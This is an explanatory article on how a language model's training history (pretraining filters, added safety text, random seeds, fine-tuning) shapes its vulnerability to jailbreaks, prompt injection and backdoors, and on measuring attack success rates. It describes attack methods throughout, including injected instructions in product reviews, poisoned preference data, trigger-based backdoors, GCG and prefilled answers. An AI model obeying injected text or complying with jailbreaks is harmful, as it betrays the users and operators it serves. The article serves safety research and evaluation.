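# How a Language Model's Training History Affects Its Susceptibility to Manipulation at Deployment

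## Training stages, attacks on deployed models, and how susceptibility is measured

A language model is a computer program that extends a passage of text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one and adds it to the passage. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers that the program combines with the passage through many multiplications and additions. A small model has about a billion weights, and a large one has many times that. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in small steps to make the text the developers want more probable. When a model declines a dangerous request, it is usually because training examples changed its weights to make refusal more probable, and training on later examples can reverse that effect.

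Two models with equal scores in mathematics or general knowledge can differ considerably in how easily a hostile prompt manipulates them. The difference comes from their training history, which is everything that shaped their weights before deployment: the data, the order of the training stages, the objectives, random choices, and any parent model.

### How a model gets its weights

The Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from every stage of training its Olmo 3 models, while most developers keep their training data secret. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole training process, and the model with 32 billion weights is a good example of it.

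Pretraining came first and took most of the time. The model learned to predict about 5.5 trillion tokens of text, much of it from crawled web pages and academic papers. Anyone who publishes on the web can contribute to such a corpus without knowing it. The developer controls the corpus by choosing which sources to include, what to filter out, how to remove duplicates and in what proportions to mix the rest. The model then trained on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and on another 100 billion to accustom it to long documents. The portion weighted towards mathematics and code already contained some instructions with answers, so pretraining was not completely separate from the training that followed.

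At this point the model could continue text but was not yet an assistant. Post-training makes it one. For Olmo 3, this began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example prompts paired with the wanted answers. About 86,000 of the roughly 2.25 million examples, just under 4 percent, came from safety datasets. DeepSeek R1, another developer's model, generated the answers in those datasets. Much of the mathematics and code came from a different outside model, QwQ-32B. A developer that works this way gives some control over its model's behaviour to whoever trained the models that supply the answers.

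The next stage was preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely. The team used DPO, a common method, with preferred answers from a fairly capable model and rejected answers from a much smaller model in the same family. The pairs therefore reflected a difference in competence more than a judgement about good conduct.

The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, an automatic checker or a second model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The prompts covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. A stage's effect on safety behaviour is hard to guess from the labels on its data. Safety was not one of the four domains, yet the score on the team's safety benchmarks rose from 65.3 to 68.8 during this stage, and reached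 83.6 when the team ran the stage about three times as long. The preceding preference stage had changed that score by half a point.

Customers then train many models further on data such as insurance claims or legal letters, which the original developer may never see. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues call this routine for ordinary users. They add that most well-intentioned developers probably do not realise it can weaken the model's safety training even when the new data contains nothing harmful.

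Outsiders can also deliberately influence post-training data. *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists three routes: publishing a dataset that a developer later uses, working as a paid annotator, and giving dishonest ratings as a user. Poisoning means placing examples in training data to change how the trained model behaves. For it to work, the effect of those examples must persist through any later training.

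A model's weights stop changing at deployment, so an attacker can then alter only its input. This input includes the operator's standing instructions, the user's message, and any web pages, emails or files the model opens. The model receives all of it as one sequence of tokens.

### Three kinds of manipulation

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Suppose a bookshop trains its assistant never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. A customer asks who the murderer is, and the assistant refuses. The customer then asks for a short scene in which the detective looks back on the case, and the assistant names the murderer. The customer wanted the same information both times, but the second prompt was less like the examples used to train the assistant to refuse.

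In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. An attacker puts instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them instead of the user's. Shao and colleagues give the example of a shop that uses a model to summarise product reviews. Someone posts a review containing an instruction to report that the product is bad, and the model does so in its summary. Their definition of a successful attack is precise enough to test. If f is the model, t is the user's task with its data, and e is the injected instruction, the attack succeeds when f(t + e) means the same as f(e), as though the user's task were absent.

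A backdoor is a behaviour learned in training that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Suppose the bookshop's training data included a few hundred conversations that mentioned marigolds, all with answers in rhyme. The assistant now answers in rhyme when a customer asks for a book on growing marigolds, and in plain prose otherwise. Testers who never mention marigolds will find nothing unusual.

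These attacks differ mainly in the access they require. A jailbreak can be carried out through a chat window, while an injection requires placing text in a document the model will open. To plant a trigger, someone must have had access to the training data months earlier, although triggers can also arise by accident. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for NIST, the American standards agency, also uses access as a criterion for classifying attacks. The OECD's summary of this taxonomy lists the attacker's goals and knowledge as the other criteria.

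### Attack success rate

The usual measure of susceptibility is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wants. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out what goes into it. A tester takes n harmful requests, applies the attack to each, and collects the model's responses. A judge J, which may be a person, a simple word filter or another language model, gives each response a 1 for success or a 0 for failure. Then

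attack success rate = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / n.

An attack success rate is specific to the model, the setting, the attacks used, and the judge that scores the results. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, show how much the setting alone can matter. VentureBeat reported that a prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time.

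Researchers need to take the same care with the set of requests. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly forbidden requests from a well-known comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues, and found that they included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Models answered between 31 and 52 percent of the 160 without any jailbreak. Many of those answers look like ordinary help that was counted as failure.

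### Comparing two histories

To measure how one part of a model's training history affects its susceptibility, a researcher trains two models that differ only in that part, then tests both with the same attacks and the same judge. Comparing two off-the-shelf models cannot isolate the effect, because they also differ in corpus, size, safety data and many other respects.

Shao and colleagues ran a controlled version of this experiment. They gave two copies of Llama-3-8b-Instruct the same further training, one on 1,000 ordinary preference examples and the other on those examples plus 100 poisoned ones, which rewarded following an embedded instruction over the original task. They then tested both models with the same injections across 49 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's task. With one of the two datasets they used, the injections' success rate was on average 0.33 higher for the poisoned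 model, while scores on standard capability tests hardly changed. Since nearly everything else was equal, the poisoned examples are the likely explanation.

Such experiments take little compute when the change comes late in training but a great deal when it comes early. Pretraining took about 47 of the 56 days needed to train Olmo 3's largest model, on up to 1,024 processors, so most research groups can't repeat it with one ingredient changed. Controlled evidence about pretraining therefore tends to come from small models. At any size, two runs on identical data end in different weights, so if each version is trained only once, part of the difference between the two models is due to chance.

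A comparison can also measure either how often attacks break a model, averaged over all prompts, or which prompts break it, and the two are easy to mix up. Suppose two models are tested on four jailbreak prompts. The first model complies 90 percent of the time on prompts A and B and 10 percent of the time on C and D, and the second does the reverse. Both average 50 percent, but they are vulnerable to different prompts, and a tester who tried only A and B would think the second model far safer.

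*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measures separately how often a model breaks and which prompts break it. The study samples 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and calculates a non-refusal rate for each prompt. The average of a model's rates measures how often it breaks. The full list of rates forms the model's profile, and the correlation between two models' profiles measures whether they break on the same prompts. A change in training data can shift the average with little effect on the profile, or the reverse.

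### Judge error

Early studies counted an attack as successful if the response did not open with a stock refusal phrase, so many rambling responses counted as successes. Most researchers now use a language model as judge. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six common judges on the same two sets of human-labelled responses. The best, JADES, splits a request into sub-questions and scores each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3 percent of one set of 400 responses and wrongly counted 5.8 percent of the failed attacks as successes. JADES's designers had built that set, but JADES also did best on the other. A simpler judge, which gives one overall verdict, was 85.5 percent accurate on the second set, but about a third of the successes it reported were failed attacks.

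*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is much more pessimistic, concluding from 6,642 human labels that judges perform only slightly better than chance on the output of attacked models. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because annotators for this study labelled only responses that one automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which excludes the easy refusals that raise accuracy elsewhere. But an attack success rate counts exactly those flagged responses, so the pessimistic estimate is relevant to measuring it. Chang and colleagues found the problem in their own data, where their judge's average non-refusal rate of 0.528 fell to 0.278 after a check against human labels.

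The effect on a comparison follows from a formula that Chouldechova and colleagues give. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures it mistakes for successes. The expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

If the judge has the same error rates on both models, the measured difference between them is the true difference multiplied by the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. With rates of 0.9 and 0.3, a real gap of 10 percentage points appears as 6. The difference keeps its sign as long as the judge is better than chance. Error rates that differ between the models are a more serious problem because they can produce a gap where none exists. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems both have a true rate of 0.5 and the judge is 80 percent accurate on each, yet the measured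 rates are 0.46 and 0.60, because the judge makes more false negatives than false positives on the first system and the reverse on the second.

Fine-tuning can make a model appear less safe when it has only become less able to answer. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on several harmless tasks, including multiple-choice science questions. Some of the resulting models had learned the answer format too well and answered questions about dangerous subjects with a single letter. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, marked many of these answers as unsafe, although a single letter can't help anyone do harm. Conclusions also changed with the choice of benchmark and judge. Anyone comparing a fine-tuned model with its parent needs to check the judge against human labels on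 responses from both models, and to read some of the responses.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack that works 8 percent of the time on a single attempt therefore has a 1 − 0.92^32, or about 93 percent, chance of working at least once in 32 attempts.

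The success rate for single attempts and the rate for the best of many are therefore different quantities, and published comparisons have mixed them. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a comparison in which a new jailbreak method scored 89 percent and an older one 31 percent on the same model, but the new method was allowed 392 responses per request and the older one a single response. In their own test on a related model, repeating each request 50 times with no jailbreak succeeded at least once for 83 percent of requests. Allowing many attempts also hides differences between training histories. Two models with single-attempt rates of 0.08 and 0.20 reach 0.93 and 0.999 after 32 attempts, so they look about equally weak.

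However, the assumption of independence often fails. If each attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 at the graphical interface had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would pass 99 percent by the 24th attempt. VentureBeat reports only 78.6 percent by the 200th. This is probably because some attacks eventually work and others hardly ever do. Suppose half of a set of prompts succeed with probability 0.16 per attempt and the other half never do. After 32 attempts, only about half the prompts will have succeeded, whereas 93 percent would have if every prompt had the average probability of 0.08. How much repetition helps an attacker therefore depends on how success rates vary across prompts, as well as on the average.

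Repeated attempts also increase the chance that the judge wrongly counts a success. If a model resisted every attack and the judge had the 5.8 percent false positive rate that Mu found for JADES, 32 attempts per request would still give a measured success rate of about 85 percent, assuming the mistakes were independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* documents a milder form of this with an attack that sends many randomly altered copies of a request. In one comparison, the attack had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterward. They advise testers to keep collecting flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

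## How pretraining data changes resistance to jailbreaks

Models learn to refuse mostly during post-training, but they acquire most of their knowledge during pretraining. Even if a jailbreak gets a model to stop refusing, it can't extract a fact that the model never learned and cannot work out.

Pretraining also shapes how distinctly a model represents harmful content. As the model processes a passage, it computes intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers examine these with a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activations to sort passages into categories such as harmful and harmless. If the probe sorts them accurately, the model represents the difference in a form that later training or a separate safeguard could use, but this does not show that anything does use it.

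### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing text on a dangerous subject from the training data keeps the knowledge out of the model. They chose biology that might help someone build a weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on the full corpus and some on a filtered one. They then tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about related topics, as a harmless stand-in for the dangerous material.

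The filter first searched the corpus for specialist terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92 percent of documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and were kept. A small classifier then checked the rest and removed those it classified as relevant. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training. The strongest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, or 8 to 9 percent of the total. A weaker version used the classifier only for the last 50 billion tokens, where it removed about 5 percent of the documents.

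The original questions were an unreliable test of knowledge, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent. The team therefore removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868 questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.2 percent and the two filtered models scored about 34 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. In a harder format, where a model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models scored at about the level of chance. Filtering barely reduced general knowledge. On a test of 57 subjects, the weakly filtered model scored 44.7 percent and the unfiltered model scored 45.7 percent.

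The filtered models also revealed less than the unfiltered one under two prompt attacks. One attack placed 16 example questions and answers before the real question. The other used GCG, an automatic search for a string of text that makes the wanted answer more probable. None of these models had learned to refuse, so the attacks tested whether a prompt could draw out knowledge, not whether it could overcome a refusal. Whether a prompt can draw out knowledge may matter more for requests that need precise facts, since compliance is of little use to an attacker if the model lacks those facts.

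Further training was a tougher test, but the filtered models still did worse than the unfiltered one after 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text. The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. Training on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but restored none of the filtered knowledge, which suggests that the knowledge was absent rather than suppressed. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute this interpretation in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They found that the slow relearning depends on incidental numerical properties of the weights as well as on missing information. Their objection concerns attackers who can retrain the model and doesn't affect the results for prompt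 attacks.

Other work suggests that interventions of this kind could become stronger. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) actively suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining on a filtered corpus. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their model with a billion weights then needed over 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a result by Rathi and Radford that filtering reduces performance on the removed subject more in larger models, although their largest model had only 1.8 billion weights.

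Filtering pretraining data gives no protection when the prompt supplies the facts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in each prompt. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one performed well. A model that can search the web is in much the same position. Circuit breaking prevented the models from using the supplied text, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood attackers who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

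A model may also infer what the filter removed. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with an artificial world of compounds and their effects. Text that named a compound and then gave its effect was acceptable, even if the effect was bad, because patients need to know about side effects. Text that started with a bad effect and then named a compound that causes it counted as harmful. The team removed all the harmful text from pretraining and then trained the model to refuse harmful requests. The model refused when asked directly. But when an attacker wrote the first word of its answer, it completed 30.6 percent of the harmful answers, using facts it had learned only from compound to effect.

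Removing every mention of bad effects brought the attack success rate close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5 to 53.9 percent. The experiment used a tiny model in a simple world, and real technical knowledge may be harder to reconstruct. Still, the result suggests that *Deep Ignorance* succeeded partly because its filter removed so much. *Deep Ignorance* deliberately erred towards discarding too much, which left little related text from which a model could infer the rest.

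### Filtering out toxic text

Most filters remove broader categories of text than a single body of knowledge. Beam's developers, for example, removed sexual content and sensitive personal data from the pretraining corpus and did safety training separately, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). But two studies from 2025 found that removing abusive or generally harmful text from a corpus can make a model harder to keep safe.

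Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different selections of it. After safety training, all the models they compared refused nearly every harmful request. They then fine-tuned each model on harmless mathematics problems and repeated the requests. The model pretrained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8 percent of them, while the one pretrained only on the safest text complied with 43.8 percent. The proposed reason is that a model that has never seen harmful material has no basis for learning how to respond to it.

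This is weaker evidence about jailbreaks than it may appear. The requests came from standard sets of harmful questions, and the "attack" was the mathematics training. Maini and colleagues give a single figure for each selection of data, so some of the five-point rise could be chance. Chance has a large effect on which jailbreaks work, as opposed to how many. Chang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.811 between two runs of one data recipe, only slightly higher than the 0.779 between different recipes. Keeping only the safest text also removes much ordinary information, which might itself affect how well safety training works.

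Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, avoided the last problem by keeping the clean text constant and adding toxic text to it. They trained models with a billion weights on a cleaned web corpus plus between 0 and 25 percent of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, and trained each version twice. Their explanation concerns the geometry of the activations. If each concept corresponds to a direction, written as a vector v of length 1, then the entanglement of concept i is

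max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j.

An entanglement value near 0 means that a developer can adjust the concept without disturbing others, and a value near 1 means that it shares its direction with another concept. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so some overlap is unavoidable. In a toy model, rare concepts were the most entangled, and adding examples of them to the training data reduced the entanglement. Results from the larger models were consistent with this. Toxicity probes were more accurate on the model trained on the most 4chan text than on the one trained on clean data, although the average improvement was only about one percentage point.

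The models trained on toxic data wrote more toxic text without intervention, but were easier to correct. Li and colleagues used steering, which shifts a model's activations away from the toxic direction while it writes. On one benchmark, weak steering reduced the toxicity score from 41.4 to 36.3 for the clean model and from 49.5 to 16.3 for the model whose training data was 10 percent toxic. DPO also worked better on the second model.

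For jailbreaks, the effect is much less certain. Li and colleagues ran GCG on 200 harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80 percent of them against the clean model and 82 percent against the model trained with toxic data. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46 percent against the clean model and 38.5 percent against the toxic-data model. That gap is 15 requests out of 200, which could plausibly be due to chance. Strong steering also damaged the toxic-data model's ability to predict ordinary text more than the clean model's, so some of the attack's extra failures may be due to poorer writing.

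The most direct evidence that filtering pretraining data can make a model more vulnerable to some prompt-based attacks comes from a small test by O'Brien and colleagues. They attacked two models that Maini and colleagues had trained, one on ordinary data and one on filtered data. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning, and it was substantially more vulnerable to prompts that included examples of compliance with other harmful requests. Both models resisted GCG fairly well.

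O'Brien and colleagues reconcile this with their own success by distinguishing knowledge from propensity. A precise technical fact appears in a small share of documents, and a model that was not trained on them cannot easily produce it. Being insulting, or attempting to help with a harmful request, is a propensity that requires no special information. A model can pick it up from almost any text, so removing the worst examples mainly leaves the model with less material for learning to recognise it.

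The distinction fits the results, but the team proposed it after seeing them, and nobody has tested it in one controlled experiment. The studies on each side differ in model size, filter, post-training and measure of success. A proper test would remove facts from one copy of a corpus and toxic text from another, train a model on each, then give both models the same safety training and the same jailbreaks. The evidence for filtering precise knowledge is fairly strong, but the evidence that filtering toxic text does harm is only suggestive.

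### Adding safety text, and when to start

If models need some contact with harmful material, a developer can keep it in the corpus in rewritten form. Maini and colleagues rewrote moderately harmful pages as educational text that explained the dangers, and compliance after the mathematics training fell to 33.6 percent. Adding dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request reduced it to 25.1 percent, and adding moral lessons reduced it to 20.0 percent.

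Li and colleagues kept the original text and inserted a short verdict, safe or unsafe, after about every hundred words. Their model also learned to write these verdicts while answering and to stop after an unsafe one. In the artificial world of compounds, this reduced the success rate of the attack that supplies the start of an answer from 30.6 to 7.6 percent without reducing accuracy on harmless questions. A larger model trained on real web text resisted both this kind of attack and GCG better than a standard model or the one Maini and colleagues had released. The model also checked its own answers as it wrote them, so it is hard to judge how much of the improvement came from pretraining.

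In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked when such text should first appear. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens and introduced Maini and colleagues' safety material at the start, after 20 percent of training, after 60 percent, or never. Until then, each model was trained only on safe text.

The answer depended on the decoding method, the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text. Ordinary decoding here meant picking each token at random from the ten most probable. When tested this way straight after pretraining, the models for which the safety material was introduced after 20 or 60 percent of training were the least likely to continue a harmful prompt. The model trained only on safe text was the most likely to do so, which agrees with the earlier finding. After harmless fine-tuning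 on mathematics, introducing the safety material at 20 percent worked best.

The other method, SafeBeam, uses a warning tag that the team had scattered through harmful passages in the training data. It keeps several possible continuations and, at each step, calculates how likely the tag is to be the next token in each one. It then discards the half where the tag is most likely. Most results with SafeBeam were best when the safety material had been in the training data from the beginning.

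The result was different again for optimised jailbreaks, which Sam and colleagues produced by running GCG separately against each model. Starting after 20 or 60 percent of training gave significantly more resistance with SafeBeam, but the starting point made no noticeable difference under ordinary decoding. This is easy to miss because, in their discussion, they mention ordinary decoding and jailbreak resistance together when praising a delayed start. Most deployed models do not use SafeBeam, so the result has little relevance to them.

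The probes help explain why. Starting earlier made harmful and harmless text easier to separate in the activations, especially when the data included warning tags. But the model with the clearest separation did not resist GCG best, and without SafeBeam the separation made no difference to GCG resistance. Similarly, in the toxic-data experiment, any advantage against GCG appeared only under strong steering. A clear internal representation of harm seems to help against optimised prompts only if an intervention acts on it while the model is generating text.

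The design also changes timing and quantity together, because a model that starts seeing safety material later sees less of it in total. Sam and colleagues reply that more material did not consistently make a model safer, but this would also be true if a moderate amount were best and timing were irrelevant. Separating the two effects requires keeping the amount of safety text fixed and changing only when the model sees it.

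### The last 500 million tokens

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, ran a similar experiment but measured something else. They made six copies, or branches, of a model with a billion weights that had been trained on about 49 billion tokens. They then trained each branch on another 500 million tokens from a single source: ordinary web text, differently filtered web text, writing about values and how AI models should behave, safety text, mathematics, or synthetic educational text. The safety text consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and criticism or revision of those drafts.

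All six then had the same SFT, which included examples of refusals, and afterward they performed similarly. The web-text branch refused 89.5 percent of harmful requests and the safety-text branch refused 88.2 percent. Their scores on general capability and following instructions were within about a point of each other.

Next came DPO on 60,000 pairs of answers chosen for general helpfulness. Nothing in this stage rewarded refusal, and every branch lost some. To measure the loss, let R(SFT) be the share of harmful requests a branch refuses after SFT, and R(DPO) the share it refuses after DPO. Then

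refusal erosion = R(SFT) − R(DPO).

The protection that a branch gets from its last 500 million tokens is the erosion of the web-text branch minus its own. Lu and colleagues averaged over three runs of the post-training and three sets of harmful requests, with these results in percentage points:

| Set of requests | Erosion, web text | Erosion, safety text | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
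| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

The average protection is therefore 32.2 − 24.0 = 8.2 points. The safety-text branch initially refused slightly fewer requests than the other branch, but ended up refusing more, at about 64 percent compared with 57 percent. Most of the gap comes from XSTest, the smallest of the three sets.

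These figures measure refusal of direct requests, not resistance to jailbreaks, because Lu and colleagues did not disguise the requests or optimise any prompts against the models. Erosion is still relevant to safety, since a model that has lost a third of its refusals needs no jailbreak for those requests. But the experiment cannot show whether the remaining refusals would withstand jailbreaks. The safety-text branch also refused more of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and a separate classifier detected at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' answers were.

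Within those limits, the effect is fairly robust. It reappeared when the team replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on arithmetic. Both branches learned the task equally well, but refusal fell 16.9 points in the web-text branch and 6.1 in the safety-text branch. The effect also appeared in a second family of models, where refusal fell 25.3 and 10.5 points respectively. It held when human votes replaced the original preference data, but the protection was only 2.3 points.

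The cause is less clear. Some of the benefit came from extra training of any kind, since a copy that went straight to SFT lost 37.8 points. Imitation of refusal phrases is unlikely to explain the rest, because the text about values contained more of these phrases than the safety text but gave no consistent protection. Mathematics and the differently filtered web text didn't help. The synthetic educational text was not about safety, yet it protected refusal on some of the tests, and after DPO its branch was statistically indistinguishable from the safety-text branch. DPO changed the weights of the web-text and safety-text branches by almost the same amount, so the safety text did not work by making the model harder to train.

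The position of the safety text in training made a large difference. Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, in opposite orders. With the safety text last, erosion on the three sets was 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 points, an average of 20.9. With the safety text first, it was 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points, an average of 35.9. The amount of text was the same in both branches, so it cannot explain the 15-point difference. Another 500 million tokens of web text were enough to remove the benefit.

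The effect also shrinks as the model's earlier training grows. At the original starting point, the 500 million tokens equaled about 1 percent of the model's earlier training data, and the protection was 9.1 points on a slightly different set of prompts. At a checkpoint of 504 billion tokens, the share was about 0.1 percent and the protection was 3.0 points, with enough variation between runs that the true value could be zero. At 4 trillion tokens, the protection was about 0.5 points. If the protection depends on the share, a model at 4 trillion tokens would need roughly 40 billion tokens of safety text at the end of pretraining to get the original effect. That may be feasible, since Olmo 3's late stage of mathematics and code was more than twice that size, but nobody has tried it at that scale.

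## How much depends on chance when the same data is trained on twice

The branches that Lu and colleagues compared all started from one partly trained model, so they shared the chance effects of its early training. Models pretrained separately have no shared starting point, even when their data is identical. A number called the seed determines the random initial weights and the order of the documents. Changing the seed changes the final weights, so two models can differ for reasons other than their data.

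*The MultiBERTs* (2021), a study of the early language model BERT, describes the underlying problem as confusing an artifact (one trained model) with a procedure (the data and method that produced it). Claims about training data are about the procedure, but the evidence for them usually comes from a single model.

Chance differences between training runs are large enough to matter on ordinary tests. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues reported in *DataDecide* (2025) that accuracy on most tasks can vary with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points between runs that use the same data recipe. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a fine-tuning study, the variation between repeated runs was about twice the error that comes from using a limited set of test questions. Single runs are still common because training is expensive. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not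 as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports one run for most of its configurations, because its experiments on models with 3 billion weights alone used about a trillion tokens. When the team repeated one configuration with two more seeds, one of the effects was no larger than the ordinary variation between checkpoints.

None of these studies measured jailbreaks. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 pretraining runs to an existing family of small models, but none of those models had learned to refuse requests. In October 2026, Chang and colleagues measured jailbreaks across repeated training runs of models that had.

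### 150 models from 25 data recipes

Chang and colleagues started from 75 models that Magnusson and colleagues had released, each with a billion weights and pretrained on 100 billion tokens. There were three models for each of 25 data recipes, each trained with a different seed. The recipes use well-known collections of web text and differ in their sources, removal of duplicates and quality filters. Chang and colleagues gave each model the same SFT and DPO twice, changing only the order of the training examples, which produced 150 models. About 111,000 of the 866,000 SFT examples concerned safety.

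All 150 models answered the same 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each, for a total of about 9.6 million responses. The team had first removed prompts that overlapped heavily with the post-training data. In 1,212 of the prompts, one of 300 harmful requests was inserted into one of 91 attack templates, which are reusable text placed around a request. WildGuard, a language model used as a judge, then labelled each response as a refusal or not.

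### How the study compares two models

If a and b are two models' profiles of non-refusal rates, with averages ā and b̄, the correlation between them is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²].

Suppose the first model has rates of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 on four prompts, and the second has 0.7, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3. Both average 0.5. The numerator is 0.32 and the denominator is 0.40, so r is 0.8. The same two prompts are dangerous for both models, but which of the two is worse differs. If the second model's rates were all 0.1 lower, r would still be 0.8, because r depends only on how far each rate is from that model's own average.

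Twenty samples give only a rough estimate of each rate. A prompt with a true rate of 0.5 will often produce 8 or 12 non-refusals instead of 10, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. To correct for this, Chang and colleagues estimated how well each model agrees with itself. They split its 20 samples in half, correlated the two halves, and used a standard formula to convert the result to a reliability for the full 20. If the halves correlate at h, the reliability is 2h / (1 + h), so a correlation of 0.896 gives a reliability of 0.945. The corrected correlation between two models is then

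r / √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second).

For one recipe, the uncorrected correlation was 0.930 between models from the same pretraining run and 0.767 between models from different runs. With a reliability of 0.945 for every model, which is typical of the study, the corrected values are 0.930 / 0.945 = 0.984 and 0.767 / 0.945 = 0.812. When the team repeated the post-training of twelve models with the same starting weights and order of examples, the corrected correlation between originals and repeats was 0.9999, which supports the correction.

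### Which prompts break a model

The averages over all 25 recipes were as follows.

| | Same pretraining run | Same recipe, different run | Different recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected correlation of profiles | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| The same, after removing the general strength of each template and request | 0.946 | 0.421 | 0.365 |
| Chance that a prompt that breaks one model at least 90 percent of the time does so on the other | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |

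A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and a new recipe lowered it by only another 0.032. The run had the larger effect for all 25 recipes. This contradicted Chang and colleagues' written prediction that the recipe would matter at least as much as the run.

The correlations in the first row are all fairly high because some templates work on nearly every model and some requests are easy to refuse. The second row covers only the 1,212 template prompts and removes these shared effects, leaving how a model responds to a particular combination of template and request. Two runs of the same recipe have much less in common in those responses.

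Jailbreaks still transfer between runs. The tenth of prompts that worked best against one model succeeded only about 7 percent less often against a model from another run of the same recipe. About 0.2 percent of prompts reversed completely, working at least 90 percent of the time on one model and at most 10 percent on the other. An attacker who has tested prompts on one run can expect most of them to be useful against another, but can't be sure which will work best.

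A profile is still distinctive enough to identify a run. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 runs and looked for the closest profile among the models with the other post-training seed. They found the right run every time, and 98 percent of the time when they used only 50 random prompts. They were much less reliable at identifying the recipe of an unfamiliar run, getting 24 out of 50 right.

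### How often a model breaks

The results differ for the average non-refusal rate. The recipe accounted for 49 percent of its variance across the 150 models, the pretraining run for 32 percent, and the post-training seed for 19 percent. The 95 percent intervals are wide, at 12 to 70 percent for the recipe, 16 to 59 for the run, and 11 to 37 for the post-training seed. The ranking also depends on the judge. With a second judge, Qwen3Guard, the run accounted for 49 percent and the recipe for 23. The data probably affects how often a model breaks, but the study can't establish that it matters more than chance.

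The two findings are compatible because the correlation between two profiles doesn't depend on their averages. In the example with four prompts, a recipe that lowered every rate by 0.1 would change how often the model breaks but not its profile's correlation with other models. A new run that swapped the rates of the first two prompts would change the correlation but not the average. In the study, the averages of the 25 recipes had a standard deviation of only 3.5 percentage points. The study's figures imply that two runs of its main recipe typically differ by about 20 points on a single prompt, but most of these differences cancel out in the average.

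One recipe, which kept only the 3 percent of documents that a classifier rated most educational, suggests that more extreme choices of data could matter more. Its models had the highest average non-refusal rate, and their profiles correlated with those of other recipes at only 0.647. None of the 25 recipes removed a dangerous subject or added safety text, so the small effect of the recipe here does not contradict the evidence that such targeted changes work.

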